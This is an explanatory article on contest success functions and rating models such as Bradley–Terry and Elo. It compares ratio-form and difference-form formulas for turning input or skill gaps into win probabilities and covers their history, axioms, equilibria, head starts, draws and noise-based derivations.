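# Contest success functions and rating models that turn skill gaps into win probabilities

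## What a contest function and a rating tell you

A contest success function, or contest function, is a formula that calculates each side's probability of winning from what all the sides bring to the contest. Economists use contest functions to study lobbying, lawsuits, advertising, patent races, election campaigns and wars. Chess and Go federations use past results to estimate a rating for each player, then use two players' ratings to predict how their next game will go. Both approaches produce a curve that links the size of an advantage to the chance of winning. Its steepness depends on the contest and can range from almost flat to almost vertical.

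Suppose one side puts in 20% more than the other, in money, troops or working hours. The most common contest function, according to Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, is the ratio form, in which the odds equal the ratio of the inputs raised to a power m:

$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} = \left(\frac{C_1}{C_2}\right)^m$$

Here $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the two sides' inputs, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are their chances of winning. If the inputs are 120 and 100 and m is 5, the ratio of inputs is 1.2 and the odds are 1.2 to the fifth power, or 2.49 to 1. The stronger side's chance of winning is then 2.49 / (2.49 + 1), or 71%. Other values of m give very different answers.

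| m | Odds for the side with 20% more | Log-odds | Chance of winning | Input ratio needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.10 to 1 | 0.09 | 52% | 81 |
| 1 | 1.20 to 1 | 0.18 | 55% | 9 |
| 5 | 2.49 to 1 | 0.91 | 71% | 1.55 |
| 20 | 38.3 to 1 | 3.65 | 97% | 1.12 |

An observer would need to watch roughly 2,000 contests in the top row, but only a handful in the bottom row, before the stronger side's win rate was two standard errors above 50%.

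### Odds, log-odds, decisiveness and strength

The odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. A 75% chance means odds of 0.75 / 0.25, or 3 to 1, and odds of 3 to 1 convert back to a chance of 3 / (3 + 1), or 75%. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are 1.10 for a side with odds of 3 to 1 in its favour, −1.10 for its opponent, and 0 for each side in an even contest.

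The ratio form is much easier to handle in logarithms, because the log-odds are m times the logarithm of the input ratio. For a 20% lead at m = 5, that is 5 × 0.182 = 0.91. Plotted against the logarithm of the input ratio, the log-odds form a straight line with slope m. This slope is the contest's decisiveness, meaning how steeply the chance of winning rises with the capability gap (how far one side is ahead on a stated scale). Near even odds, a 1% lead in input adds about m/4 percentage points to the chance of winning. That is a quarter of a point at m = 1 and about five points at m = 20, where a 1% lead gives a side about a 55% chance of winning.

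If m shrinks to zero, each side has an even chance of winning whatever the inputs. Hirshleifer (1989) pointed out in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* that at the other extreme, as m grows without limit, the formula becomes the standard Lanchester equations of military combat, in which the larger force (after adjusting for fighting effectiveness) is certain to win.

The parameter has several names. Hirshleifer called it the "mass effect parameter", while Hausken (2016) reports that writers on rent-seeking call it the decisiveness or contest intensity parameter. Jia and colleagues describe contests with a low value as "noisy". Other texts write the parameter as μ or r, where this one uses m.

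Strength is the corresponding idea in rating models. In the Bradley–Terry model, each player's strength is a positive number, and a player's chance of winning is their strength divided by the sum of the two players' strengths. Strengths of 3 and 1 give the stronger player a 3/4 chance, as do strengths of 300 and 100, because only the ratio matters. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) surveys the model at length.

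The ratio form has the same shape as the Bradley–Terry model, with $C^m$ in place of strength, so a side with 20% more input at m = 5 has 2.49 times the strength. A rating gap already reflects how decisive the game is and converts into odds with no further parameter, but converting a gap in money or manpower requires a value for m. A side that is 20% stronger in the Bradley–Terry sense always has a 55% chance of winning, while a side with 20% more input can have anything from a 50% to a nearly 100% chance, depending on m.

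### Input, performance and result

What a side puts into a contest, how well it performs on the day and whether it wins are separate, and luck can affect the relationship between any two of them. The chess ratings in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* (Elo, 1978) are based on the difference between what players put in and how well they perform. A player's performances vary around an average, which the rating estimates. Elo expected the weakest player in a class 200 rating points wide to play about as well on a good day as the strongest on an off day.

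Jia and colleagues set out the same idea for contests in general: each side's performance depends on its effort and a random term, and the side with the better performance wins. They review an example from Baye and Hoppe in which firms compete for a patent by paying for independent trials. Each trial yields a design of random value, and the firm with the best single design gets the patent. If one firm runs 120 trials and its rival runs 100, each of the 220 designs is equally likely to be the best, so the first firm wins with probability 120/220, or about 55%. This is the ratio form with m = 1. Although the best design always wins, a 20% lead in trials raises the firm's chance only slightly above half, because all the luck is in how good each firm's designs turn out to be.

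Luck can also affect the choice of winner after the contestants have performed. In a laboratory study, *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*, Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2020) multiplied each participant's effort by a random factor to get a performance. In one format, they then drew the winner by a lottery weighted by the two participants' performances. They treat the random factor as uncertainty about how well someone does, and the lottery as a different kind of uncertainty, about who gets the prize.

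A value of m applies only to the scale on which it was measured. Jia and colleagues treat effort as something produced from money, staff and equipment, and it need not grow in proportion to spending. If effort grows with the square root of money and m is 5 on the effort scale, then m is 2.5 on the money scale, and a firm with a 20% larger budget wins 61% of the time, not 71%.

### A chance of the whole prize or a share of it

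Hirshleifer noted that the p in the formula can mean either the probability of taking the whole prize or the fraction of the prize that a side receives for certain. With 100 at stake, inputs of 120 and 100, and m = 1, the stronger side either has a 55% chance of getting 100 or is certain to get 55. Dickson et al. (2018), in *Rent seeking incentives in share contests*, list contests for public funds, land conflicts and competition for foreign aid as examples of the second case.

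The averages are equal, so players who care only about averages should behave the same under both readings. When Cason and colleagues tested this, their theory predicted the same effort in both formats, 34.6 for a prize of 100 in the less noisy version. Participants typically put in more effort than predicted in both. Their effort was higher, and their payoffs were lower and more unequal, when a single winner took the prize than when the players divided it. So data from one kind of contest are an unreliable guide to the other, even when the formula is identical.

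The difference is even larger for a forecast, because winner-take-all and shared contests have very different spreads of outcomes. A firm that holds 71% of a market year after year has not shown that it would win 71% of fights for a monopoly. If the stronger side has a 71% chance of winning a winner-take-all contest, the weaker side takes the whole prize 29% of the time, which never happens in a shared contest.

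In one of Hirshleifer's numerical examples, a side that puts in nothing against an opponent that puts in about 66 still has p = 0.067. This is believable as a share of the spoils, and Hirshleifer argues that a conqueror finds it costly to locate and extract all of them. If p were a probability, a country that offers no resistance would win the war one time in fifteen.

A side's probability of winning roughly equals its share of the prize when the prize consists of many small pieces and the sides contest each piece separately under the same conditions. A side with a 55% chance at each of a thousand contracts will win about 55% of them. In chess, a draw counts as half a win, so an expected score (the average result per game) of 0.75 can mean three wins and a loss in four games, or two wins and two draws.

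### How separate fields reached the same formula

Ernst Zermelo wanted to rate chess players fairly in tournaments where some had played more games than others. Zermelo (1929), in *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung*, gave each player an unknown strength and set a player's chance of winning at that player's strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. He then looked for the strengths that made the actual results most probable, and tried the method on the New York tournament of 1924. According to Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, Zermelo simply asserted the formula, at a time when the psychologist L. L. Thurstone was using the normal (bell) curve for similar comparisons.

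Few others noticed the paper. Glickman found no citation of it in the literature on paired comparisons before 1955, and David and Edwards (2001), in *The Evaluation of Tournament Outcomes*, credit the mathematicians John Moon and Leo Moser with bringing it to statisticians in the mid-1960s. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry had already published the same model, with the same numerical procedure, in 1952 as a way to compare experimental treatments two at a time.

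R. Duncan Luce derived the ratio form in 1959 from the psychology of choice. His axiom implies that the relative chance of picking one option over another doesn't depend on what else is on offer. For example, someone who picks tea twice as often as coffee will still do so when juice is added to the menu. Jia and colleagues trace contest functions in general back to Luce, though they also point to a 1958 advertising model that already had the ratio form.

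Arpad Elo, a physicist, began his work on chess ratings in 1959 as chairman of a United States Chess Federation committee. The federation adopted his system in 1960, and the World Chess Federation did so in 1970. Elo based the system on the assumption that performances follow a normal curve. His book treats the logistic curve, which is Zermelo's formula on a logarithmic scale, as an alternative, so Glickman's description of Zermelo's model as the basis of the system is only roughly right.

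Economists were the last to take up these functions. In 1980 Gordon Tullock used the ratio form to analyse rent-seeking, which is spending resources to capture a privilege such as a monopoly or subsidy. In 1989 Hirshleifer compared it with a second family, the difference form, in which the odds depend on how many units one side is ahead.

Why did they all arrive at the same formula? Hamilton and colleagues collect about two dozen derivations. A short one, due to the statistician I. J. Good, assumes that odds multiply along a chain: if A is a 2 to 1 favourite over B, and B is a 3 to 1 favourite over C, then A is a 6 to 1 favourite over C, an 86% chance of winning. If this holds for every three players, and one number per player is enough to fix the odds, the Bradley–Terry formula follows.

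The condition fails, though, when styles matter, so that A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A. Hamilton and colleagues also remark that several of the two dozen derivations are close to restatements of one idea, so they are not two dozen separate confirmations. The derivations are reasons to try the formula first, but whether it fits a given contest has to be checked against that contest's results.

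### Questions to answer before turning a gap into odds

1. On what scale does the gap lie? "20% ahead" has a clear meaning for money or troops, where zero means none. It has no meaning for Elo ratings, because, as Elo stressed, the numbers are arbitrary and only differences count. On the usual scale, where 400 points mean odds of 10 to 1, a player on 2400 against one on 2000 has a 91% expected score, and a player on 1200 against one on 1000 has 76%. Both are "20% ahead".

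2. Which curve applies? Inputs of 120 against 100 and of 1,200 against 1,000 are the same gap in the ratio form. In the difference form the second gap is ten times as large.

3. How steep is the curve? Anyone who states a chance of winning on the strength of a lead in inputs has picked a value of m, openly or not. The value should come from the results of comparable contests, with inputs on the same scale.

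4. How many rounds and rivals are there? At m = 1 a 20% lead wins a single round 55% of the time, but it wins a best-of-101 match about 82% of the time if the rounds are independent. Rivals pull the other way. With more than two sides, each side's chance is its own $C^m$ over the sum of everyone's, so a side with 120 against four rivals with 100 each wins 23% of the time at m = 1, 38% at m = 5 and 91% at m = 20.

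5. Has anyone tested the curve at gaps that large? Curves that agree closely for small gaps can part company at big ones. Elo's normal and logistic curves both give 0.76 at a 200-point lead, but at 800 points the underdog's expected score is about four times as high on the logistic curve. There may also be a ceiling. Jerdee and Newman (2023), in *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, add a luck share to the formula, meaning a fraction of contests that go to either side as if by a coin toss, however unequal the two are. A luck share of 10% would hold even an infinitely strong side to 95%, and would cut the 97% in the bottom row of the table to 93%.

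## Choose between the ratio formula and the difference formula

Suppose one side puts in 120 units and the other puts in 100. The stronger side has a 69% chance of winning under both the ratio form with m = 4.4 and the difference form with k = 0.04. If both sides put in ten times as much, the ratio form still gives 69%, but the difference form gives 99.97%. The choice of formula therefore matters to anyone who fits a curve to small contests and then forecasts a large one.

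### Both formulas, for two sides and for many

For two sides with inputs $C_1$ and $C_2$, the chance that side 1 wins is

$$p_1=\frac{C_1^m}{C_1^m+C_2^m}\ \ \text{(ratio form)}\qquad\qquad p_1=\frac{1}{1+e^{k(C_2-C_1)}}\ \ \text{(difference form)}$$

and side 2 has the remaining chance. The decisiveness parameters m and k are positive numbers, and e is about 2.718. In the difference form the log-odds are k($C_1-C_2$). At k = 0.04, a 20-unit lead therefore means log-odds of 0.8, or odds of 2.23 to 1.

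With N sides, the chance of side i is

$$p_i=\frac{C_i^m}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}C_j^m}\ \ \text{(ratio form)}\qquad\qquad p_i=\frac{e^{kC_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{kC_j}}\ \ \text{(difference form)}$$

where j runs over all the sides, including i. Both formulas follow one recipe: turn each side's input into a positive number, its impact, and give each side a chance equal to its share of the total impact. The impact is $C^m$ in one case and $e^{kC}$ in the other. A side with 120 against two rivals with 100 each wins 53% of the time under either formula, at the values of m and k above.

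The parameter m has no unit, but k has one, such as "per soldier" or "per million dollars", and a value of k can't be interpreted without it.

### Where extra input pays most

The table sets a side with varying input against an opponent who stays at 100.

| Input of side 1 | Ratio form, m = 4.4 | Difference form, k = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.8% |
| 50 | 4.5% | 12% |
| 80 | 27% | 31% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
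| 120 | 69% | 69% |
| 200 | 95% | 98% |

Both columns trace an S. Each extra unit adds more to the chance than the one before it, up to an inflection point, and less after that. In the difference form the inflection point always lies at equal inputs, where one more unit adds k/4 to the chance, or one percentage point at k = 0.04. In the ratio form it lies below equality, at

$$\frac{C_1}{C_2}=\left(\frac{m-1}{m+1}\right)^{1/m},\qquad p_1=\frac{m-1}{2m}$$

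At m = 4.4, the inflection point is at an input of 90, where the chance of winning is 39%. If m is 1 or less, there is no inflection point at any positive input, and returns diminish from the first unit.

Hirshleifer counted this against the ratio form. In war, he argued, the big gain comes when a side goes from slightly fewer troops than the enemy to slightly more, so returns should rise all the way up to equality. He cited the military historian T. N. Dupuy's curves for battles between Allied and German forces in the Second World War, which have inflection points close to equal forces. Dupuy attributed the small displacement from equality to the German army's greater effectiveness per unit.

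This is weak evidence for the difference form, because a fairly decisive ratio form also has its inflection point close to equal inputs. In the ratio form, the inflection point is at 79% of the opponent's input when m is 3, 92% when m is 5 and 99.5% when m is 20. Only in a contest with a low m would it be far enough from equality to tell the formulas apart.

### Multiplying both inputs, or adding to both

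The ratio form leaves the odds unchanged when every side's input is multiplied by the same number, a property economists call scale invariance, or homogeneity of degree zero. The difference form leaves the odds unchanged when every side adds the same amount to its input, which is translation invariance.

| Inputs | Ratio form, m = 4.4 | Difference form, k = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 against 10 | 69% | 52% |
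| 120 against 100 | 69% | 69% |
| 1,200 against 1,000 | 69% | 99.97% |
| 1,120 against 1,100 | 52% | 69% |

*An axiomatization of difference-form contest success functions* (Cubel and Sanchez-Pages, 2016) recommends scale invariance when the inputs are money or military units, because the units of measurement should not matter. That reason is not quite enough, since someone who switches from counting soldiers to counting battalions can rescale k in the difference formula to keep every win probability the same. Scale invariance also implies that a war between armies of 1.2 million and 1 million is as uncertain as a skirmish between 120 and 100 soldiers, which may be false. If luck affects each soldier independently, it averages out in a large army, and the larger contest should be more predictable.

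But the difference form has an equally awkward implication, which Hirshleifer raised himself in a later article. It gives the same odds for a battle of 1,000 soldiers against 999 as for a battle of 3 against 2, though almost anyone would expect the extra soldier to matter more in the smaller battle. The ratio form matches that expectation. At m = 1, the larger side wins 60% of the time at 3 against 2 and 50.03% of the time at 1,000 against 999.

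Translation invariance suits scales with an arbitrary zero, such as Elo ratings, and contests in which equal efforts cancel out unit for unit. Cubel and Sanchez-Pages trace the idea to work on income inequality, where one school holds that inequality stays the same when everyone's income rises by the same sum, and another when it rises by the same percentage. Both views are mathematically sound, and so are both contest functions.

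### The choice is a choice of scale

Take the difference form and feed it the logarithms of the inputs. Since $e^{m\ln C}=C^m$, the impact of a side becomes

$$e^{k\ln C_i}=C_i^{k}$$

which is the ratio form with m equal to k. Jia and colleagues note the equivalence, which also works in the other direction: the ratio form applied to $e^C$ is the difference form.

Both formulas use the logistic curve, but the ratio formula applies it to the difference between the logarithms of the two sides' inputs, and the difference formula applies it to the difference between the inputs themselves. When the input is money, the ratio formula assumes that each doubling of a budget adds the same amount to the log-odds of winning, while the difference formula assumes that each extra million does.

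Nobody has to choose one extreme or the other. Cubel and Sanchez-Pages mention a family of contest functions, which Hwang derived in 2012, that has the ratio form and the logistic difference form as special cases. A family with this feature is easy to write down. Let the log-odds be

$$\frac{k\,(C_1^{a}-C_2^{a})}{a}$$

With a = 1 this is the difference form, and as a shrinks towards 0 it becomes the ratio form with m = k. If a = 0.5 and k is set so that 120 has a 69% chance of beating 100, then 1,200 has a 93% chance of beating 1,000. You can estimate a from the results of contests of many sizes.

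### Independence from third parties

Scale invariance and translation invariance don't determine a formula by themselves. In *Contest success functions*, Skaperdas (1996) derived both formulas from axioms, the key one being Luce's independence from irrelevant alternatives, applied to contests. Both formulas satisfy it because the odds between sides i and j are $(C_i/C_j)^m$ for the ratio formula and $e^{k(C_i-C_j)}$ for the difference formula, however many rivals take part.

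If the odds between two contestants don't depend on who else competes, a forecaster can build a many-sided contest out of two-sided ones. But this assumption can fail. A third candidate in an election takes more votes from the candidate she resembles than from the other one, which changes the odds between those two.

Cubel and Sanchez-Pages object to a related axiom, consistency, under which the chances in a smaller contest are proportional to the chances in the full one. A team with no chance at all of winning a tournament would then have no chance of beating any team that does have one. They replace the axiom with another, in which the log-odds between two contestants equal the difference between their chances in the full contest. The resulting formula is linear, not logistic. For two sides it is

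$$p_1=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\big(h(C_1)-h(C_2)\big)$$

with a floor at 0 and a ceiling at 1, where h is an increasing function. A side that is far enough ahead wins for certain, which can't happen in the logistic formula with finite inputs. When h is the natural logarithm the formula is scale-invariant: a 20% lead gives 59%, and a side with 2.72 times its rival's input cannot lose.

Their axiom limits how strong a favourite can be. Two chances can't differ by more than 1, so the log-odds between any two contestants who both have some chance in the full contest can't exceed 1. The favourite's chance of winning a head-to-head match between them is therefore at most about 73%, and chess and most team sports have many stronger favourites than that.

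### Peace and surrender

Hirshleifer's main argument against the ratio form concerns the inputs the sides would choose. Suppose each side picks its input C to maximise its profit, Vp − C, where V is the prize's value to that side. He looked for equilibria, where neither side could gain by changing its input while the other's stayed the same.

In the ratio form, peace, where both sides put in nothing, is never an equilibrium. The two sides would share the prize equally, but either could take all of it by putting in a single cent, because any positive input beats zero with certainty. One-sided surrender isn't an equilibrium either. The winner would still win with a smaller input, so it always wants to spend less. Once its spending is tiny, the side that surrendered can profitably come back in.

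In the difference form with k = 0.04 and a prize worth 100 to each side, the first unit of input raises a side's chance of winning only from 50% to about 51%. That gain is worth 1, which is what the unit costs, and every later unit adds less. Neither side gains by arming, so each has an expected payoff of 50. Peace also holds for any smaller prize, but it breaks down once the prize V exceeds 4/k, which is 100 here.

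One side surrenders only when the two sides are unequal in some way, as in Hirshleifer's example of a side that puts in nothing and keeps p = 0.067. The prize is worth 400 to side 1 and 100 to side 2, again with k = 0.04. Side 1 puts in 65.8, which gives it a 93% chance of winning, and the profits are 307.4 and 6.7. Side 2 can't do better by putting in more. An extra unit raises its chance of winning most when the inputs are equal, and even there the unit is worth only 0.04 × ¼ × 100 = 1 to it, which is what the unit costs. At any lower input, an extra unit is worth less than it costs.

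Goel and Goyal (2023), in *Optimal tie-breaking rules*, prove that the two sides' equilibrium inputs are proportional to their valuations in a broad class of ratio-form contests. For the same prizes and m = 1, their solution gives inputs of 64 and 16, so side 1 wins 80% of the time. Side 2 fights but earns only 4, less than it gets by surrendering in Hirshleifer's example.

Hirshleifer's model rules out peace and surrender under the ratio form. Both do happen, so the model is missing something, but the contest function need not be the problem. His sides meet only once and can start a fight at no fixed cost. If starting one cost at least half of the prize, two sides would stay at peace under the ratio form as well.

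Some of the military evidence is also less relevant than it looks. *The Power of Passivity in the Hirshleifer Contest Under Small Noise* (2025) supports the idea that inaction can be worthwhile by citing medieval Europe and the First World War, when defenders had the advantage. But an army in trenches or behind castle walls has put in a great deal of effort. A country that surrenders without fighting and keeps some of its wealth is a much better example, though p is then a share of the spoils rather than a probability of winning.

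### Why the difference form is hard to use in games

In the difference form, an extra unit of input raises either side's chance of winning by the same amount, $k\,p_1p_2$, whichever side is ahead. If the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other, that unit is worth four times as much to the first side. So if a unit costs both sides the same, they can't both be content with a positive input at the same time.

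Even if both sides value the prize equally, the difference formula gives no equilibrium in pure strategies when the prize is large. Neither side can settle on a definite input, so both have to randomise. Suppose the prize is worth 400 to each side and k = 0.04. Each side's best reply is then to put in 65.8 more than its rival. If side 1 puts in 65.8, side 2 wants 131.7, then side 1 wants 197.5, and so on. Once the rival's input passes about 307, it is better to put in nothing. The rival then cuts its own input to 65.8, and the escalation starts again.

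*Equilibrium in the symmetric Hirshleifer contest* (Ewerhart and Sun, 2018) shows that two identical sides have exactly one equilibrium, in which each draws its input at random from a finite list that includes zero. *The n-player Hirshleifer contest* (Ewerhart and Sun, 2024) shows that with more than two sides, equilibria are in pure strategies when the contest is noisy, and at most one side puts in anything. When noise is low, at least some sides randomise.

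*The Power of Passivity* gives an example with three identical sides that corresponds, at k = 0.04, to a prize of 203. Two of them each put in about 127 with probability 0.42, about 64 with probability 0.20, and otherwise nothing. The third always stays out. About 17% of the time, the two active sides together spend more than the prize is worth.

According to Jia and colleagues, economists have used the difference form less than the ratio form because the difference form often has no pure-strategy equilibrium. That makes it less convenient for economists but doesn't affect whether it gets the odds right. A forecaster who already knows both sides' inputs doesn't need an equilibrium. The ratio form can have the same problem, so economists often restrict m to 1 or less to ensure that a pure-strategy equilibrium exists.

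A difference-form contest can regain a settled outcome if each unit of effort costs more than the one before. Goel and Goyal assume that an input of C costs C²/2, and they find a unique pure-strategy equilibrium when the contest isn't too steep. But the first bit of effort then costs almost nothing, so both sides always put in something. With prizes of 400 and 100 and k = 0.04, for example, the inputs are about 4 and 1. Quadratic costs therefore rule out both peace and surrender, the outcomes that made Hirshleifer's formula attractive.

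### Head starts, draws and relative differences

There is a simpler way to let a side with no input keep some chance, which is to add a constant to its impact in the ratio form:

$$p_i=\frac{b_i+a_iC_i^m}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(b_j+a_jC_j^m\right)}$$

Here $b_i$ is side $i$'s head start, which does not depend on its input, and $a_i$ is a weight for how effective that input is. Yu (2026), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, derives this formula from axioms for contests with at least three sides.

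With a head start, the ratio formula also produces Hirshleifer's two outcomes, peace and surrender. In this example, m and both weights are 1, and both head starts are 25. If the prize is worth 100 to each side, the first unit of input adds one percentage point to a side's chance, and peace is an equilibrium. If the prize is worth 400 to side 1 and 100 to side 2, side 1 puts in 50 and side 2 puts in nothing, giving side 1 a chance of (25 + 50)/(25 + 50 + 25), or 75%. Peace and surrender are therefore evidence that a side with no input keeps some chance of winning, not that the odds depend on differences.

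Head starts break scale invariance. In Yu's example, three sides have inputs of 2, 1 and 0, and each has a head start of 1, so the leading side's chance of winning is 3/6. If all the inputs double, its chance becomes 5/9, because the head starts stay the same size. Yu therefore proposes a weaker condition based on the percentage by which side i's effort cuts side j's chance, and the percentage by which j's effort cuts i's. The ratio of these two cuts must stay the same when all inputs are multiplied by the same number. In the example, side 1's effort cuts side 2's chance by a third, and side 2's effort cuts side 1's by a sixth. After doubling, the cuts are 4/9 and 2/9, so the ratio is still two to one.

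An idle rival also affects the odds when there are head starts. In Yu's example, adding an idle third side lowers the leader's chance of winning from 60% to 50%. This makes sense for a lottery in which every entrant gets one free ticket, but much less for a war, because a forecaster could change the odds just by listing more neutral countries.

Modeling draws requires a similar constant. Jia and colleagues describe a formula in which each side's chance of winning is its impact divided by the sum of s and the total impact, and the chance of a draw is s divided by the same sum. With m = 1, s = 30 and inputs of 120 and 100, the sides win 48% and 40% of the time and draw 12%. A weakness of this formula is that the draw rate depends only on the total impact, so inputs of 200 and 20 also give 12%. In another version, side 1's chance is $C_1^m/(C_1^m+cC_2^m)$, with c above 1, and side 2's is the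 same with the sides swapped. At m = 1 and c = 1.3, draws happen 13% of the time at 120 against 100 and 4% of the time at 200 against 20. This version is also scale-invariant, and it suits games in which evenly matched players draw more often than mismatched ones.

If the organisers settle every draw in the first version by tossing a fair coin, each side gains half of the 12% chance of a draw, which gives a ratio form with a head start of 15 each.

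*Relative difference contest success function* (2015) combines the two families in another way, by making the chance of winning depend on the relative difference between efforts. Multiplying both efforts by the same number therefore doesn't change the odds. The size of the prize doesn't affect whether a pure-strategy equilibrium exists, whereas in Hirshleifer's formula increasing the prize alone can eliminate one.

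### When the larger side always wins

As m or k grows without limit, the curve becomes a step, where the side with more input always wins and equal sides each have a one-half chance. Lanchester's equations of combat are this limit of the ratio form. Economists call the same step the all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays their bid and the highest bidder takes the prize, and have used it to model lobbying, patent races and election campaigns.

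The choice between the ratio form and the difference form no longer matters at this limit, because the outcome depends only on which side is ahead. The side with more money also has the larger logarithm of money, so both forms put the same side ahead.

A real contest can be nearly deterministic when the gap is large but not when it is small. In the ratio form, a side with twice its opponent's input has a 99% chance of winning at m = 6.6. A side with a 20% lead needs m = 25 to reach 99%, and one with a 1% lead needs m of about 460. In the difference form with k = 0.04, a lead of 115 units gives a 99% chance whether the opponent has 10 units or 10,000. Before using a deterministic model, a forecaster should check that the gap is large for the value of m or k that applies. For example, Lanchester's equations may predict the winner fairly well when one side outnumbers the other two to one, but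 poorly when the ratio is 101 to 100.

### A rule for choosing

The ratio form is the better default for inputs with a true zero, such as money, troops or working hours, unless results contradict it. It gives sensible answers when the contest grows or shrinks, and m can be compared between contests that use different units. However, it can underestimate the chances of a side that puts in very little. If such sides sometimes win, adding a head start sized to match how often they do can correct for this.

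The difference form suits scales that are already logarithmic or have no true zero, such as ratings. Using it for raw inputs requires evidence that a fixed lead is worth the same at every size. Hirshleifer suggested that the ratio form fits a uniform battlefield with full information, while the difference form fits wars with refuges, poor information and a victor who gets tired or distracted. These last conditions explain why a loser may keep something, which adding a head start to the ratio form can also allow, but not why a lead of one soldier should count for as much among thousands as among five.

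The best check is to compare contests that have the same input ratio but different sizes. If the stronger side wins about as often in the large ones as in the small ones, the ratio form fits. With the numbers from the start of this section, ten contests at 1,200 against 1,000 would nearly settle the choice. The difference form gives the weaker side a 0.03% chance of winning each one, so a single win for that side would be strong evidence against the difference form. If the ratio form is right, the stronger side has only about a 2% chance of winning all ten.

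If all the available contests are about the same size, their results can't show which formula fits better. A forecast for a much larger contest should then give the odds under both.

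## Work out what makes a contest decisive

The steepness of a contest function depends on how much luck comes between a side's input and the result. If you know where luck comes in, you can guess whether m will be nearer 1 or 20 before you have results to fit.

### Luck in the performance

Suppose each side's performance is its input plus a random shock θ, and the better performance wins. Side 1 then wins whenever its rival's shock exceeds its own by less than side 1's lead:

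$$p_1=\Pr(\theta_2-\theta_1<C_1-C_2)$$

The contest function is therefore the cumulative distribution of the difference between two shocks. If the shocks are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, their difference is also normal, with standard deviation σ√2, so

$$p_1=\Phi\!\left(\frac{C_1-C_2}{\sigma\sqrt2}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. With σ = 28.5, a 20-unit lead gives a 69% chance, the same as the difference form with k = 0.04. Halving σ raises it to 84%.

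The logistic curve needs a slightly different shock, one with a longer tail on the lucky side. In this distribution, the extreme-value distribution, the chance of a shock below z is exp(−e^(−kz)). To see why it works, convert each performance y into u = e^(−ky), which gets smaller as the performance gets better. The chance that side i performs worse than y is exp(−$a_i$u), with $a_i=e^{kC_i}$. That is also the chance that a random wait lasts longer than u when it ends at a constant rate $a_i$. So the contest works like two random waits, and the side whose wait ends first wins:

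$$p_1=\int_0^\infty a_1e^{-a_1u}\,e^{-a_2u}\,du=\frac{a_1}{a_1+a_2}=\frac{e^{kC_1}}{e^{kC_1}+e^{kC_2}}$$

This is the difference form, and k is 1.28 divided by the standard deviation of the shock. At k = 0.04, the standard deviation is 32 units.

The ratio form comes from a shock that multiplies the input instead of adding to it. Jia and colleagues report Jia's result that, with more than two sides, the ratio form holds if and only if the independent shocks follow the inverse exponential distribution, in which the chance of a shock below z is exp(−αz^(−m)). The constant α cancels out of the odds. The logarithm of this shock follows the extreme-value distribution, so m is 1.28 divided by the standard deviation of the logarithm of the shock. This gives m a concrete meaning:

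| m | Standard deviation of the log of the shock | Effect on performance of a day one standard deviation better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.57 | 13 times as good |
| 1 | 1.28 | 3.6 times as good |
| 5 | 0.26 | 29% better |
| 20 | 0.064 | 7% better |

The inverse exponential distribution has a mean only when m exceeds 1 and a variance only when m exceeds 2. Jia and colleagues say it has neither, which is true only when m is 1 or less.

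With only two sides, other shocks can give the same formula. Hirshleifer and Riley (1992) derived the ratio form with m = 1 from exponential shocks. But if three sides have inputs of 2, 1 and 1, exponential shocks give the strongest side a 53% chance of winning, while the ratio form gives it 50%. You can't tell from two-sided results alone which kind of shock is at work, and you may need to know before you forecast a contest with many entrants.

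Only luck that differs between the sides matters. Rain that slows two runners by the same amount cancels out. If two normal shocks have equal variance and a correlation of 0.75, their difference has half the standard deviation it would have if they were independent, so a given lead is worth twice as many standard deviations. Identical equipment and conditions therefore make a contest more decisive, even if neither side's own performance becomes more predictable.

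Noise can also explain draws if a side must outperform its rival by a factor t to win and anything closer is a draw. With inverse exponential shocks, side 1 wins with probability $C_1^m/(C_1^m+t^mC_2^m)$, which is the scale-invariant draw formula with c = t^m. If c = 1.3, a side must perform 30% better than its rival to win when m = 1, but only 5.4% better when m = 5.

### Luck in the verdict

The person who picks the winner can also add luck. Jia and colleagues review Skaperdas and Vaidya's model of a trial, in which a judge weighs the two sides' evidence and forms a probability of guilt. If the judge starts out undecided and the plaintiff's evidence is 20% stronger, this probability is 55%. If the judge then rules at random, finding against the defendant with that probability, the trial is a ratio-form contest with m = 1. If the judge instead always sided with the more probable account,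 the plaintiff would be certain to win on the same evidence.

Some organisers have a reason to tilt the contest, because a side that values the prize less tries less hard, which lets the favourite relax as well. Jia and colleagues report Nti's finding that an organiser who wants the most total effort, and who can only choose among contest functions with diminishing returns, should give extra weight to the side with the lower valuation. If the organiser could use any rules, the best choice would be the steepest possible contest, in which the higher effort wins for certain as long as it reaches a minimum equal to the favourite's valuation.

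### The best of many draws

The patent example with 120 trials against 100 is a case of a general rule. Let side i make $n_i$ independent draws from one distribution, with F(z) the chance that a single draw falls below z. The chance that all of its draws fall below z is F(z) to the power $n_i$. If u = −ln F(z), this is exp(−$n_i$u), so the random waits reappear, now with rates $n_1$ and $n_2$:

$$p_1=\frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}$$

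The odds of winning equal the ratio of draws for any distribution F, as long as two draws never tie. This holds whether most ideas are mediocre and a few brilliant, or all are about equally good.

*Auctioning Entry into Tournaments* (Fullerton and McAfee, 1999) studies research tournaments, and Jia and colleagues describe how *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games* (Baye and Hoppe, 2003) extends that work. Baye and Hoppe's tournament, the source of the patent example, matches the ratio form only if every firm pays the same price per trial and all firms run their trials in parallel, without seeing one another's results. Firms can only buy whole trials, and the prize isn't fixed, because the best design is likely to be more valuable when the firms run more trials in total. A suitable change to the distribution of values makes the prize fixed.

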